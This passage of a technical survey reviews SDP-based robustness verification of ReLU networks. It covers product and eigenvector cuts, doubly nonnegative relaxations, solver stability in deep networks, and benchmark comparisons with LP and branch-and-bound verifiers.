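The cut does not tighten the SDP when the network has one hidden layer and no constant terms and the input box is centred at zero, because the SDP's ceiling is then never above the upper line. The two-neuron example, z₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and z₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), meets these conditions, so its bound stays at 2.414ε.

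Batten and colleagues also split the large matrix P into smaller ones, each covering two consecutive layers. The optimum stays the same if neighbouring matrices agree on every entry they share. A faster version requires them to agree only on the activations, not on their products. On a network with five hidden layers of 100 neurons, the faster version verified 24 of 100 images, compared with 75 when all shared entries had to agree and 21 for the LP. Nearly all of the SDP's advantage over the LP on that network therefore depended on passing information about products from one layer to the next.

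### Multiplying two inequalities

The product of two nonnegative quantities is nonnegative, so the reformulation-linearisation technique (RLT) derives new constraints by multiplying pairs of valid linear inequalities. It expands each result and replaces every product of variables with its entry in P. The basic SDP already contains one such cut, since its input bound comes from multiplying x − l ≥ 0 by u − x ≥ 0.

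The cuts below use the difference r = z − y. In the real network, r equals max(0, −y), the neuron's negative part, so it is never negative. The pre-activation is y = z − r, and the ReLU equation becomes zr = 0.

For a neuron with a single input, product cuts can replace the triangle's upper line. Take z = ReLU(x) with x in [−4, 1], where the upper line is 5z ≤ x + 4. When zx = z², the following identity holds:

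20(x + 4 − 5z) = 15(1 − z)(x + 4) + (1 − x)(x + 4) + (x + 4 − 5z)².

In the SDP, the last term is nonnegative because P is positive semidefinite, and the middle term is nonnegative because of the input bound. Adding the product cut (1 − z)(x + 4) ≥ 0 therefore makes the left-hand side nonnegative, which gives the upper line. A similar identity gives the upper line for every interval [l, u] with |l| ≥ u. For the other unstable intervals, the product cut r(x − l) ≥ 0 gives it.

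Products can also remove errors that arise between layers. In the example from Mao and colleagues, averaging two real inputs gave a first-layer output u₁ with value 1 and square 2, and the SDP then allowed the neuron ReLU(u₁ − 1) to output 0. With that output, the neuron's negative part is 1 − u₁. Both u₁ and this negative part must be nonnegative, so their product, u₁ − u₁², must be too. In the false solution the product is 1 − 2 = −1, so adding this constraint excludes it.

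### Cuts on the two-neuron example

In the false solution of the two-neuron example, x₁ equals εe, and x₂ has length ε and is perpendicular to e. The negative parts are

r₁ = 0.207εe − ½x₂ and r₂ = 0.207εe + ½x₂.

Their inner product is 0.043ε² − 0.25ε² = −0.207ε². The cut r₁r₂ ≥ 0, or (z₁ − y₁)(z₂ − y₂) ≥ 0 in the original variables, therefore excludes this solution.

To find the new bound, write s and t for the sum and difference of the output vectors, and a and b for the sum and difference of the negative parts:

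s = z₁ + z₂, t = z₁ − z₂, a = r₁ + r₂, b = r₁ − r₂.

Since y₁ + y₂ = 2x₁ and y₁ − y₂ = 2x₂, we have s − a = 2x₁ and t − b = 2x₂.

1. The vector x₁ has length at most ε, so ‖s − a‖² ≤ 4ε². Expanding this gives ‖s‖² ≤ 4ε² − ‖a‖² + 2s·a.

2. Adding the two ReLU equations gives s·a + t·b = 0. Since t = 2x₂ + b, it follows that s·a = −2x₂·b − ‖b‖², which is at most 2ε‖b‖ − ‖b‖².

3. The cut gives ‖a‖² ≥ ‖b‖², because the difference between these squares is 4r₁·r₂.

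Combining the three steps gives

‖s‖² ≤ 4ε² + 4ε‖b‖ − 3‖b‖².

The right-hand side is largest at ‖b‖ = 2ε/3, where it equals 16ε²/3. The objective e·s is at most ‖s‖, so the bound is 4ε/√3, or about 2.309ε. The SDP attains this bound when x₁ is turned about 16° away from e, in a direction perpendicular to x₂.

Multiplying a negative part by an input bound works better. In the original false solution, the product of ε − x₂ and r₂ is 0.207ε² − 0.5ε² = −0.293ε², so the cut (ε − x₂)r₂ ≥ 0 also excludes it. By symmetry, the cut (ε + x₂)r₁ ≥ 0 excludes it too.

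Adding these two cuts gives ε(e·a) + x₂·b ≥ 0. Let k = e·a, so that the objective is 2e·x₁ + k. Step 2 and the combined cut give s·a ≤ 2εk − k² for k up to ε. Since s = 2x₁ + a, the left-hand side equals ‖x₁ + a‖² − ‖x₁‖², and therefore

e·x₁ + k ≤ ‖x₁ + a‖ ≤ √(ε² + 2εk − k²).

The objective is then at most 2√(ε² + 2εk − k²) − k. This bound is largest at k ≈ 0.37ε, where it equals (√10 − 1)ε, or about 2.162ε. Values of k above ε give less than 1.83ε.

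The SDP also attains this bound, with a solution that satisfies every other product of two inequalities drawn from the input bounds, z ≥ 0, z ≥ y and the upper lines. Adding those products therefore cannot lower the bound to the true maximum of 2ε.

| Added to the basic SDP | Bound |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.414ε |
| Upper lines | 2.414ε |
| r₁r₂ ≥ 0 | 2.309ε |
| (ε + x₂)r₁ ≥ 0 and (ε − x₂)r₂ ≥ 0 | 2.162ε |
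| All products of two of these inequalities | 2.162ε |

The example contradicts two published statements about which products are useful. Ma and Sojoudi prove that the basic SDP already implies r² ≥ 0 for each neuron, where r is the neuron's negative part, and conclude that product cuts only add computing time. Their proof does not cover r₁r₂ for two different neurons. *Tight Neural Network Verification via Semidefinite Relaxations and Linear Reformulations* (Lan, Zheng and Lomuscio, 2022) also lists the products of negative parts as weaker than positive semidefiniteness, which is true only for squares.

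The constraints that DeepSDP places on pairs of neurons are products of a different kind. Azuma and colleagues state them for every two neurons in the network, including neurons in different layers. Because z₁r₁ and z₂r₂ are zero, the constraint on a pair simplifies to

z₁r₂ + z₂r₁ ≥ 0.

Both terms are 0.5ε² in the false solution, so the bound stays at 2.414ε. The same constraint helped, however, with the two identical neurons discussed earlier.

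### Choosing which products to add

A network has far too many pairs of inequalities for a solver to include every product. Lan and colleagues start from the SDP with upper lines and concentrate on products that link one layer to the next. For an activation x in [l, u] and a neuron z in the next layer with output in [l′, u′], they use

- (z − l′)(x − l) ≥ 0,
- (z − l′)(u − x) ≥ 0,
- (u′ − z)(x − l) ≥ 0.

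Two layers of 100 neurons give 30,000 of these inequalities. The paper also derives cuts within a layer, including products of a neuron's upper line with another neuron's output, but leaves them out of its algorithm because the network's weights don't indicate which are important.

For the cuts between layers, the weights do give an indication. A neuron's output depends most on the inputs with the largest weights, so the algorithm adds the cuts for those inputs first:

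1. For each neuron, rank its inputs by the absolute value of their weights.
2. Add the three cuts for a chosen share of the highest-ranked inputs, and solve the SDP.
3. If the bound doesn't prove robustness, increase the share and solve again.

Each round keeps the earlier cuts, so the bound never gets looser. For the neuron ReLU(0.5x₁ − x₂ + 0.1) with inputs in [0, 1], Lan and colleagues found that the cuts for x₂ alone removed nearly as much of the false region as the cuts for both inputs.

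They tested the ranking on random networks with two inputs, two outputs and 4 to 10 hidden layers of 15 neurons. The first 20% of the cuts brought most of the improvement, while later ones added less and took more time. The cuts also helped more in deeper networks, where the SDP without them was looser.

None of their products includes a negative part, so the two-neuron bound stays at 2.414ε. Products of negative parts with the previous layer's bounds would be a natural addition, although a solver would again need to choose among them.

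### Cuts along one direction

Product cuts start from known inequalities, while another approach starts from the SDP's solution and looks for combinations of variables whose squares are too large in it. Let X be the part of P that holds the products, and v the vector of activation values. Any real behaviour of the network satisfies X = vvᵀ, but the SDP requires only that X − vvᵀ is positive semidefinite. So for any combination t = φ·v, the SDP's value for t², which is φᵀXφ, can be larger than the actual square of t but never smaller.

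Requiring the two to be equal is not a convex constraint. If t lies between l and u, however, the chord of the parabola gives the cut

P[t²] ≤ (l + u)t − lu.

This is the input bound applied to a combination of variables. Splitting the range of t into shorter pieces gives shorter chords, which are closer to the parabola. But a real behaviour only has to satisfy the chord for the piece that contains its value of t, so the verifier cannot impose all the chords at once.

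Ma and Sojoudi solve this problem with an auxiliary linear program. It searches for a single linear inequality that holds in every piece but fails at the SDP's current solution. If it finds one, the algorithm adds it to the SDP, solves the SDP again and repeats. The directions φ are those in which X exceeds vvᵀ the most. Ma and Sojoudi call the added inequalities nonconvex cuts because they come from a nonconvex constraint, though the inequalities themselves are linear.

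The tests used small classifiers for the Iris dataset, which describes flowers by four measurements. The basic SDP certified every test point for the network with 5 hidden layers but none for those with 10 or 15. Adding the cuts certified 80% of the points for the 10-layer network. For the 15-layer network, the method certified 60% when it divided each range at 5 points and 100% when it divided each range at 20. The 10-layer problems took about two and a half minutes each, and more than half of that time went to finding cuts. The basic SDP in these tests appears not to have bounded the hidden activations, so ordinary interval bounds might have closed part of the gap.

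Ma and Sojoudi also argue that the bound converges to the exact value as the number of pieces and rounds grows. Their proof assumes that a cut always exists when X differs from vvᵀ. No cut exists if the solution is an average of real behaviours, because every linear inequality that holds for the behaviours also holds for their average. The proof therefore has a gap, though it might be repairable because such a solution cannot loosen the bound.

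*A Semidefinite Relaxation Based Branch-and-Bound Method for Tight Neural Network Verification* (Lan, Brückner and Lomuscio, 2023) gives a way to choose the directions in advance. The quadratic part of a neuron's ReLU equation is z² − z(w·x), and its matrix has only one negative eigenvalue, (1 − √(1 + ‖w‖²))/2. Let t be the combination of x and z given by the corresponding eigenvector. If P[t²] equals t² for every neuron, then the values in the top row of P satisfy all the ReLU equations and the bound is exact. The verifier therefore needs only one direction per neuron.

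For each neuron, their SDP imposes the chord over the whole range of t. If this relaxation is too loose, the verifier picks the neuron with the largest error, splits the range of its t in half and solves one SDP for each half. Repeated splitting can in principle close the gap.

In the two-neuron example, these cuts have no effect until the verifier starts splitting. For the first neuron, t is proportional to 1.366y₁ + z₁, which ranges from −2.73ε to 4.73ε. At the false solution, the chord allows a square of up to 18.1ε² and the actual square is 10.1ε², so the cut does not exclude that solution.

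### What the cuts add on trained networks

Batten and colleagues trained an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons and tested it at several perturbation sizes. At ε = 0.03, 0.035 and 0.04, the basic SDP verified fewer images than the LP, although it took longer to solve. The SDP with upper lines verified more images than either. The basic SDP can therefore be looser than the LP in a trained network as well as in examples built by hand.

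The table below combines several papers' results on five other MNIST networks. The entries are percentages of the first 100 test images, except the basic SDP's results in the first three rows, which use Raghunathan and colleagues' 1,000 images. The product and eigenvector methods include the upper lines. "Better bounds" are pre-activation bounds from symbolic interval propagation, which tracks how each neuron depends on the input and is tighter than interval arithmetic.

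| Network | Basic SDP | Upper lines, interval bounds | Products, interval bounds | Upper lines, better bounds | Products, better bounds | Eigenvector cuts and splits, better bounds | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained against attacks | 82 | 80 | 88 | 91 | 94 | 92 | 94 |
| Trained against an LP bound | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Trained against an SDP bound | 80 | 80 | 84 | 84 | 84 | 84 | 84 |
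| 5 hidden layers of 100 | 52 | 60 | 82 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 91 |
| 8 hidden layers of 100 | 22 | 22 | 56 | 35 | 70 | 47 | 86 |

Batten and colleagues compared their 91% on the first network with the basic SDP's 82%. But the basic SDP had used interval bounds, and adding the upper lines with those bounds gives only 80%. The improvement on this network therefore came from the better bounds, as did the improvement on the third. The effect of the upper lines is harder to isolate on the two deeper networks, because the paper that reports the basic SDP's results gives the source of the bounds only for the paper's own algorithm. The upper lines added 8 and 0 points if the basic SDP used interval bounds there too, or 23 and 13 points if it used the better bounds.

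The effect of the product cuts is clearer, because Lan and colleagues ran both methods with the same bounds. On the deeper networks, the cuts added between 15 and 35 points, using at most 20% of those available. Even with interval bounds, the product cuts did better on these networks than the upper lines with better bounds. Solving took 1.1 to 2.5 times as long with the cuts, reaching three hours per image on the deepest network.

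The eigenvector method verified fewer images than the product cuts on three of the five networks and the same number on the other two. The 2023 paper doesn't compare its method with the product cuts, but the SDP with upper lines scored the same in both papers on all five networks, which suggests that the test conditions were similar. The two kinds of cuts would be easy to combine, since both are linear in P.

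Lan and colleagues also report an improvement from 0% with the triangle LP to 82% on a much larger network, with seven hidden layers of 1,024 neurons. That network was trained to minimise a bound based partly on interval arithmetic, and interval arithmetic alone verified 80%, so the SDP's gain over interval arithmetic was two percentage points. On a similar network trained for larger perturbations, the product cuts verified 26%, matching the ceiling, and interval arithmetic verified 22%.

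### The exact formulation behind the cuts

*A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming* gives a stronger condition on P that would make all cuts unnecessary. It puts the positive and negative parts of every neuron, z and r, in a single vector with the slack of each input constraint, such as ε − x. All of these are nonnegative in a real network. The matrix P now holds all of their products and must be completely positive, which means it is a sum of terms vvᵀ where every v has only nonnegative entries.

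In the basic SDP, P is also a sum of terms vvᵀ, but the entries of v may be negative. The ReLU equation requires the products zr from all the terms to add up to zero. In the basic SDP, a positive product in one term can cancel a negative product in another, which allows false outputs. In a completely positive matrix, no product is negative, so every product must be zero and each term satisfies the ReLU equation on its own.

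The terms must also satisfy the network's linear equations separately. To ensure this, the formulation includes each equation a·v = b together with its square, (a·v)² = b². If ξ is the entry of a term that stands for the constant 1, the two conditions imply that the sum of (a·v − bξ)² over all terms is

b² − 2b·b + b² = 0,

so every square in the sum is zero. Each term then corresponds to a real behaviour of the network, and P is an average of real behaviours. Since the objective is linear, the bound is exact. Theorem 4.1 of the paper proves this for networks of any depth with inputs in a bounded region with flat sides.

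The problem is convex but still hard, because even checking whether a matrix is completely positive is NP-hard. A natural replacement is to require that P be doubly nonnegative, meaning that it is positive semidefinite and has no negative entries. Up to size 4 × 4, the doubly nonnegative matrices are the same as the completely positive ones, but larger matrices can be doubly nonnegative without being completely positive.

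Corollary 4.2.2 of *A Unified View* shows that if the formulation includes two inequalities with their slacks and squared equations, this relaxation already implies their product cut. A verifier that added every product of the inequalities it uses would therefore arrive at this relaxation. In the two-neuron example, the relaxation gives 2.162ε, whereas the completely positive formulation gives the true maximum of 2ε. Successively larger SDPs approximate the completely positive condition more closely, but their size grows quickly.

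The paper measured the tightness of the doubly nonnegative relaxation on 100 random networks with two inputs, ten hidden neurons and one output. The relaxation was often exact, and its median error was orders of magnitude smaller than that of the earlier SDPs. DeepSDP and the SDP with upper lines were exact on some of the networks, while the basic SDP was exact on none. Allowing negative entries in P again raised the error to between 243 and 51,000 times the true value. That version had no bounds on the hidden activations, so these figures exaggerate what the basic SDP loses by omitting the nonnegativity condition.

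### Solving the doubly nonnegative relaxation

The doubly nonnegative relaxation is harder to solve than the basic SDP because its matrix has more rows and every entry has its own inequality. *(DNN)²* (Zhang, Papalia and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of variables by writing P as YYᵀ, as Chiu and Zhang did for the basic SDP, but with only two columns in Y. If Y has n rows, this leaves 2n variables instead of about n²/2. The factorization also makes P automatically positive semidefinite.

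The smaller problem is not convex, so a solver can stop at a local optimum that is not global. Using its value as a bound could certify a network that is not robust. The solver therefore needs a certificate of optimality, which consists of multipliers, one for each constraint, that make a certain matrix S positive semidefinite. For the basic SDP the multipliers are usually unique, so computing S is enough to tell whether the solution is optimal. In the doubly nonnegative relaxation, many entries of P are zero at the optimum and many sets of multipliers are valid. The set that the solver returns may then give an S that is not positive semidefinite, even if the solution is optimal.

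Zhang and colleagues search for the valid multipliers that maximize the smallest eigenvalue of S. If this eigenvalue is not negative, the solution is optimal and its value is a safe bound.

The experiments used 100 random networks for each of several widths and depths, all with two inputs. The doubly nonnegative relaxation was exact in all but two instances. The two-column solver found its optimum in 84% to 100% of cases, depending on network size, and the test never certified a suboptimal solution. The basic SDP became looser as the networks grew.

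In a separate timing test, Zhang and colleagues used networks with k hidden layers of k neurons, all weights equal to 1 and a single allowed input. A standard solver ran out of memory at k = 11, which is only 121 hidden neurons, while the time for the two-column method grew much more slowly. This comparison leaves out the search for the certificate's multipliers, which is itself an SDP as large as the original relaxation and was solved with a standard solver in these experiments. The method therefore needs a faster search before it can give safe bounds on larger networks. It also remains open whether the relaxation is exact as often on larger, trained networks.

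## What comparisons on trained networks show

When inputs lie in a box, the SDP usually verifies more images on a trained network than the triangle LP does, and often far more, but it takes much longer to solve. Since about 2021, verifiers that use that time for case splits instead have matched or beaten the SDP on most box problems.

### The first measurements, in 2018

Raghunathan and colleagues compared the two relaxations on three MNIST networks. Solvers and rival methods have improved so much that these results are now mostly history, but they still show which networks benefit from the SDP. No network's training used the basic SDP:

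- The gradient-trained network has one hidden layer of 500 neurons, and its training kept an earlier SDP-based bound on its gradient small.
- The LP-trained network has the same size, and its training minimised an LP-based bound.
- The attack-trained network is the one with three hidden layers discussed earlier.

Every method was tested on the same 1,000 random test images with ε = 0.1. The table gives the percentage of images that each method failed to certify. The last row gives a lower bound on this percentage for every method.

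| | Gradient-trained | LP-trained | Attack-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic SDP | 20% | 20% | 18% |
| Triangle LP | 97% | 22% | 100% |
| Gradient bound | 35% | 93% | not applicable |
| Attack succeeded | 15% | 18% | 9% |

The LP and the gradient bound each did well only on the network trained for it, and even there the basic SDP did better, slightly in one case and clearly in the other.

The number of unstable neurons explains much of the difference between the first two columns. On a typical image, 75% of the neurons in the gradient-trained network (about 375) can switch between on and off, compared with 20% (about 100) in the LP-trained network. The LP is inexact only at these neurons. On the LP-trained network, it failed on only four percentage points more images than the attack broke, which left the SDP little room for improvement. The SDP closed half of that gap. This pattern agrees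 with the theory of stable neurons, but two networks are not enough to establish a rule, and the paper doesn't give the share of unstable neurons for the third.

On most of the images that the SDP failed to certify, the network was close to making a mistake. After the attack, the correct class still led by 1.2 on average on these images, compared with 4.5 on the certified ones. A stronger attack might have made the network misclassify some of the uncertified images.

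### Whether the comparison was fair

Interval arithmetic gives exact bounds for the two networks with one hidden layer, so loose bounds did not weaken the LP. The difference between 97% and 20% therefore comes entirely from the relaxations.

The comparison is less clear for the attack-trained network, because both methods used interval arithmetic for the second and third hidden layers, where it is loose. Using the same bounds for both is fair, but the LP's upper lines depend heavily on them. The 100% shows that the LP fails with interval bounds, and it may do better with tighter ones. Better bounds later raised the share of images verified on this network by the SDP with upper lines from 80% to 91%.

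Chiu and Zhang removed this uncertainty in 2023 by repeating their tests with boxes instead of balls. They used the same three networks and again gave both relaxations the same tight pre-activation bounds. They counted how many of the first 1,000 correctly classified images each method verified. For branch and bound, they again used α,β-CROWN with a limit of 300 seconds.

| Training | ε | LP | SDP without pre-activation bounds | SDP with them | Branch and bound | Ceiling from attacks |
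|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.02 | 686 | 859 | 898 | 881 | 910 |
| Normal | 0.03 | 278 | 617 | 729 | 713 | 775 |
| Normal | 0.05 | 10 | 127 | 267 | 238 | 401 |
| Against attacks | 0.10 | 314 | 760 | 791 | 791 | 831 |
| Against attacks | 0.13 | 46 | 574 | 632 | 673 | 731 |
| Against attacks | 0.15 | 11 | 366 | 484 | 535 | 626 |
| Against the LP bound | 0.10 | 829 | 828 | 855 | 818 | 868 |
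| Against the LP bound | 0.13 | 689 | 713 | 768 | 743 | 791 |
| Against the LP bound | 0.15 | 545 | 597 | 672 | 672 | 727 |

The SDP verified more images than the LP in every row when both used the same bounds, closing between 66% and 95% of the gap between the LP and the ceiling. On the attack-trained network at ε = 0.10, the LP now verified 314 images, so the interval bounds probably contributed to its complete failure in 2018. Even with better bounds, though, the LP verified far fewer images than the SDP, which verified 791.

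The SDP without pre-activation bounds outperformed the LP in every case except the LP-trained network at ε = 0.10, where it verified one fewer image. Its advantage returned at larger ε, where more neurons are unstable.

The SDP stayed tight on networks with four, six and nine hidden layers only with the pre-activation bounds, as it did on balls. That comparison averages bounds over only ten images, with nine wrong classes each.

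### Running time

At the 2018 rate of about 25 minutes per image, the SDP would take 17 days to process 1,000 images on one machine. The LP, at 5 minutes per image, would take three and a half days. Chiu and Zhang's low-rank solver took 1.5 to 4 minutes per image on a laptop, but for smaller networks, on which the LP took 3 to 17 seconds.

The time to solve the SDP grows quickly with the size of the network. An MNIST classifier with 200 hidden neurons requires a matrix with about a million entries. Chiu and Zhang consider this close to the limit of standard solvers, whose worst-case time grows as the sixth power of the number of rows. That worst case arises when the number of constraints grows in proportion to the number of matrix entries. The basic SDP has only a few constraints per neuron, so its solution time grows closer to the cube of the number of rows.

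A small convolutional network for CIFAR-10, with two convolutional layers and a layer of 100 neurons, has 3,072 inputs and 6,244 hidden neurons. Its SDP matrix has 9,317 rows, over nine times as many as the MNIST classifier's. Even if solving time grows only with the cube of the number of rows, this SDP would take roughly 850 times as long to solve.

Using the SDP to compute its own pre-activation bounds is also too slow, because it would require solving two more SDPs for every hidden neuron. In practice, these bounds come from an LP or from bound propagation. A deep network's SDP bound therefore depends partly on the looser methods it is meant to improve on.

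In *Enabling Certification of Verification-Agnostic Networks via Memory-Efficient Semidefinite Programming*, Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues (2020) tried to make semidefinite verification feasible for larger networks. "Verification-agnostic" networks are ones that were not trained to suit a verifier. The paper's solver, SDP-FO, is a first-order method, so it uses only gradients and takes many quick steps instead of the few slow ones an interior-point solver takes. It works on the dual problem and never stores the full matrix. This solves the memory problem, but the solver still took many hours per image.

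### Losing the interior in deep networks

*Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification* (2025) identified another obstacle. Interior-point solvers work with strictly feasible matrices P, which satisfy the constraints and have only positive eigenvalues. None of the Gram vectors of such a matrix is a linear combination of the others. If the SDP has no strictly feasible solution, the solver may become numerically unstable.

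To test for this, the paper finds the allowed matrix whose smallest eigenvalue is as large as possible. If that eigenvalue is positive, the SDP has an interior, and if it is positive but tiny, the interior is very thin. The tests used 50 problems for each depth, on normally trained networks with 20 neurons per layer. The eigenvalues below were computed on MNIST images shrunk to 5 × 5 pixels, using a solver with 512-bit arithmetic. The success rates come from full-size images and ordinary arithmetic.

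| Hidden layers | Average eigenvalue | Basic SDP solved | Solved without bounds on hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 100% | 100% |
| 6 | 8 × 10⁻⁸ | 100% | 100% |
| 8 | 4 × 10⁻⁹ | 98% | 100% |
| 10 | below solver error | 14% | 100% |
| 12 | below solver error | 0% | 100% |
| 16 | below solver error | 0% | 66% |

Every two extra layers made the interior 12 to 23 times thinner, until the solver could no longer detect it. Dropping the bounds on the hidden layers worked best of the five proposed repairs. Allowing an error of 0.01 in each ReLU equation also helped, and the solver then solved 78% of problems at twelve layers, but this loosened the resulting bound more than dropping the hidden-layer bounds did. Rescaling the matrix or the weights helped little.

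Bounds on hidden layers can thin the interior of the feasible set because they limit the smallest eigenvalue of P, which is never larger than any diagonal entry. A neuron's vector is no longer than its upper bound u, so its diagonal entry is at most u². A single neuron with u = 0.001 therefore limits the smallest eigenvalue to 10⁻⁶.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the eigenvalue still fell with depth when those bounds were removed, and also when they were kept and the ReLU equations were removed instead. The paper's theory doesn't explain the fall either. Its first argument concerns neurons that are always off, but it applies only when the computed upper bound is exactly 0, and the preprocessing already deletes those neurons. Its second argument limits the eigenvalue by the size of the weights, but this limit tends to grow from layer to layer.

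Even when a solve fails, there are dual multipliers that prove bounds arbitrarily close to the SDP's optimum, which limits the harm to verification. The paper shows that this SDP's feasible set is bounded, so by a standard duality theorem its optimum equals the best bound that dual multipliers can prove. In general, an SDP without an interior can have a gap between the two. The multipliers may still have to grow without limit as the bound approaches the optimum.

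A problem with one number x illustrates this. Maximise x over positive semidefinite matrices with rows (1, x) and (x, X), where X ≤ 0. The only allowed value of x is 0. Applying the semidefinite condition to the vector (1, −s) gives 1 − 2sx + s²X ≥ 0, or

x ≤ 1/(2s) + (s/2)X ≤ 1/(2s), for every s > 0.

The multiplier on the constraint X ≤ 0 is s/2. Proving that x ≤ 0.001 requires a multiplier of 250, and proving that x ≤ 0.000001 requires 250,000. No finite multiplier proves that x ≤ 0. A solver with ordinary arithmetic eventually loses accuracy as the multiplier grows, but every bound along the way is valid.

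The same is true of the full SDP if the verifier computes its bound from the multipliers, as Chiu and Zhang's does, and corrects it for numerical error. The verifier gets this correction by multiplying the magnitude of the dual matrix's most negative eigenvalue by an upper limit on the trace of P. Dropping the bounds on the hidden layers helps the solver, but it also makes that limit much larger in a deep network, which can make the correction larger.

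The success rates also count a problem as solved only if the solver closes the gap to within 10⁻⁶. Proving robustness requires only a negative bound on the margin, so some of the failed runs may have been good enough to prove it.

The paper reports the same problem in four networks from earlier research, including the three in Chiu and Zhang's table, but this evidence is weak. The test used one image per network and ordinary arithmetic, and it gave values between −0.00018 and 0.00011. The true value can't be negative, because every real input gives a feasible P, so the error was at least as large as most of the values being measured. Chiu and Zhang's solver also obtained good bounds on three of these networks. The clear failures begin at about ten layers, which is deeper than most networks in the SDP literature.

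### Spending the time on case splits

An LP-based verifier can solve many easier problems in the time the SDP takes. On the attack-trained network at ε = 0.10, a simple form of bound propagation took about 10 milliseconds per image, while the SDP took 87 seconds. Bound propagation could run about 8,700 times in those 87 seconds, enough to try every combination of on and off states for 13 neurons. A verifier can split many more neurons if it skips branches it has already proved safe.

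In 2018, the SDP still certified more images on the gradient-trained network than Tjeng and Tedrake's mixed-integer solver, which splits the problem into cases. Raghunathan and colleagues report that the SDP left 20% of images uncertified and the solver left 30%. But the solver could also process convolutional networks, which were too large for the SDP, and it left only 4.4% and 7.2% of images uncertified on convolutional versions of the other two networks.

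By 2023, the SDP with pre-activation bounds and branch and bound verified about the same number of images on small networks with box inputs. Across the nine rows of Chiu and Zhang's table, the SDP verified a total of 6,096 images and branch and bound verified 6,064. The SDP did better on the normally trained network, and branch and bound did better on the attack-trained one at the two larger values of ε. The reported average times were 0.2 to 43 seconds for branch and bound and 87 to 229 seconds for the SDP.

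Those averages probably make branch and bound look too fast. At ε = 0.10 on the attack-trained network, branch and bound left 40 images undecided. Spending the full 300 seconds on each of them would have brought the average over 1,000 images to at least 12 seconds, but the reported average is 2 seconds. Either the averages leave out these images or the verifier stopped early on them.

Stopping early would also explain why branch and bound verified 11 fewer images than the plain LP on the LP-trained network at ε = 0.10. Case splits decide every image if they run long enough, and the exact solver of Salman and colleagues had already settled this network at the same ε. With more time, branch and bound could therefore probably have verified more images than the table shows.

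Case splits do better on larger networks. In 2024, Zhou and colleagues tested them on seven convolutional networks from Dathathri and colleagues, with ε = 0.3 for MNIST and 2/255 for CIFAR-10. Zhou and colleagues' own method adds the cuts it infers to β-CROWN. The table gives the percentage of images verified and the average time, with a limit of 200 seconds.

| Network | β-CROWN | With inferred cuts | Ceiling |
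|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CNN-A-Adv | 71% (4 s) | 75.5% (13 s) | 76.5% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv | 45.5% (5 s) | 49% (4 s) | 50% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv-4 | 46.5% (1 s) | 48.5% (2 s) | 49.5% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Mix | 42.5% (5 s) | 48.5% (10 s) | 53% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Mix-4 | 51% (1 s) | 56% (5 s) | 57.5% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv | 47.5% (6 s) | 54.5% (18 s) | 65% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv-4 | 56% (3 s) | 62% (10 s) | 63.5% |

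On five of the seven networks, the stronger method came within 1.5 percentage points of the ceiling, so even an exact SDP could add little. Only CNN-A-Mix and CNN-B-Adv leave much room for a tighter relaxation, and stronger attacks may reduce that room by lowering the ceiling.

Verification competitions use even larger networks. The networks in two 2024 benchmarks, based on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, are far too large for a full SDP. Zhou and colleagues verified 125 of at most 168 problems on the first and 140 of at most 157 on the second, taking about 13 seconds per problem. Their method is part of α,β-CROWN, which won the competition in 2021, 2022 and 2024. None of the other verifiers in their comparison solves SDPs.

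### SDP methods in late 2026

Researchers now solve the full SDP mainly to get very tight bounds on small networks or to measure how loose another method is. The November 2026 paper on affine-image propagation by Chiu and colleagues calls bound propagation highly effective for boxes and presents its own SDP-based method for balls.

Two networks appear in both this paper and the tests by Zhou and colleagues. On the CIFAR-10 network CNN-A-Adv, a verifier using case splits with inferred cuts verified 49% of images for a box of radius 2/255, one percentage point below the ceiling. For a ball of radius 32/255, the same verifier reached 13.5%, with a ceiling of 63.5%. When Chiu and colleagues added case splits to the new SDP-based method, it reached 49% on the ball. The results for the second network, CNN-A-Adv-4, follow the same pattern.

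The two tests differ in their pre-activation ranges as well as in the shape of the input set. Each first-layer neuron has 48 weights, and its pre-activation range is at least 2.3 times as wide for this ball as for the box. More neurons are therefore likely to be unstable on the ball, which would make the problem harder to solve by case splitting whatever the shape.

The new method extends to boxes, at least in theory. For a ball, it uses one multiplier to limit the total squared change in the inputs, while for a box it uses one multiplier for each input, and their sum enters the bound. As before, it replaces the semidefinite constraint with a condition on the absolute values in each row of a matrix.

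The two-neuron example shows that this shortcut can keep the SDP's advantage on a box. The sum of ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(x₁ − x₂) is x₁ + ½(|y₁| + |y₂|), where y₁ and y₂ are the two pre-activations. For any λ > 0, ½|y| is at most ½λy² + 1/(8λ), and y₁² + y₂² equals 2x₁² + 2x₂², which is at most 4ε². The sum of the outputs is therefore at most

ε + 2λε² + 1/(4λ).

The best λ gives a bound of (1 + √2)ε, or about 2.414ε, the same as the SDP's. The matrix in this example is diagonal, so the row condition doesn't loosen the bound.

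The row condition loses tightness with dense random weights. For the network with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons, the same calculation gives a bound of about 94,000, while the full SDP's bound is at most about 44,000 and the LP's is at least 500,000. A method that needs roughly as much computation as bound propagation could therefore keep much of the SDP's advantage on wide networks with box inputs. Chiu and colleagues report no experiments on boxes, so it is unknown whether the method would help on trained networks or verify more images than case splits do in the same time.
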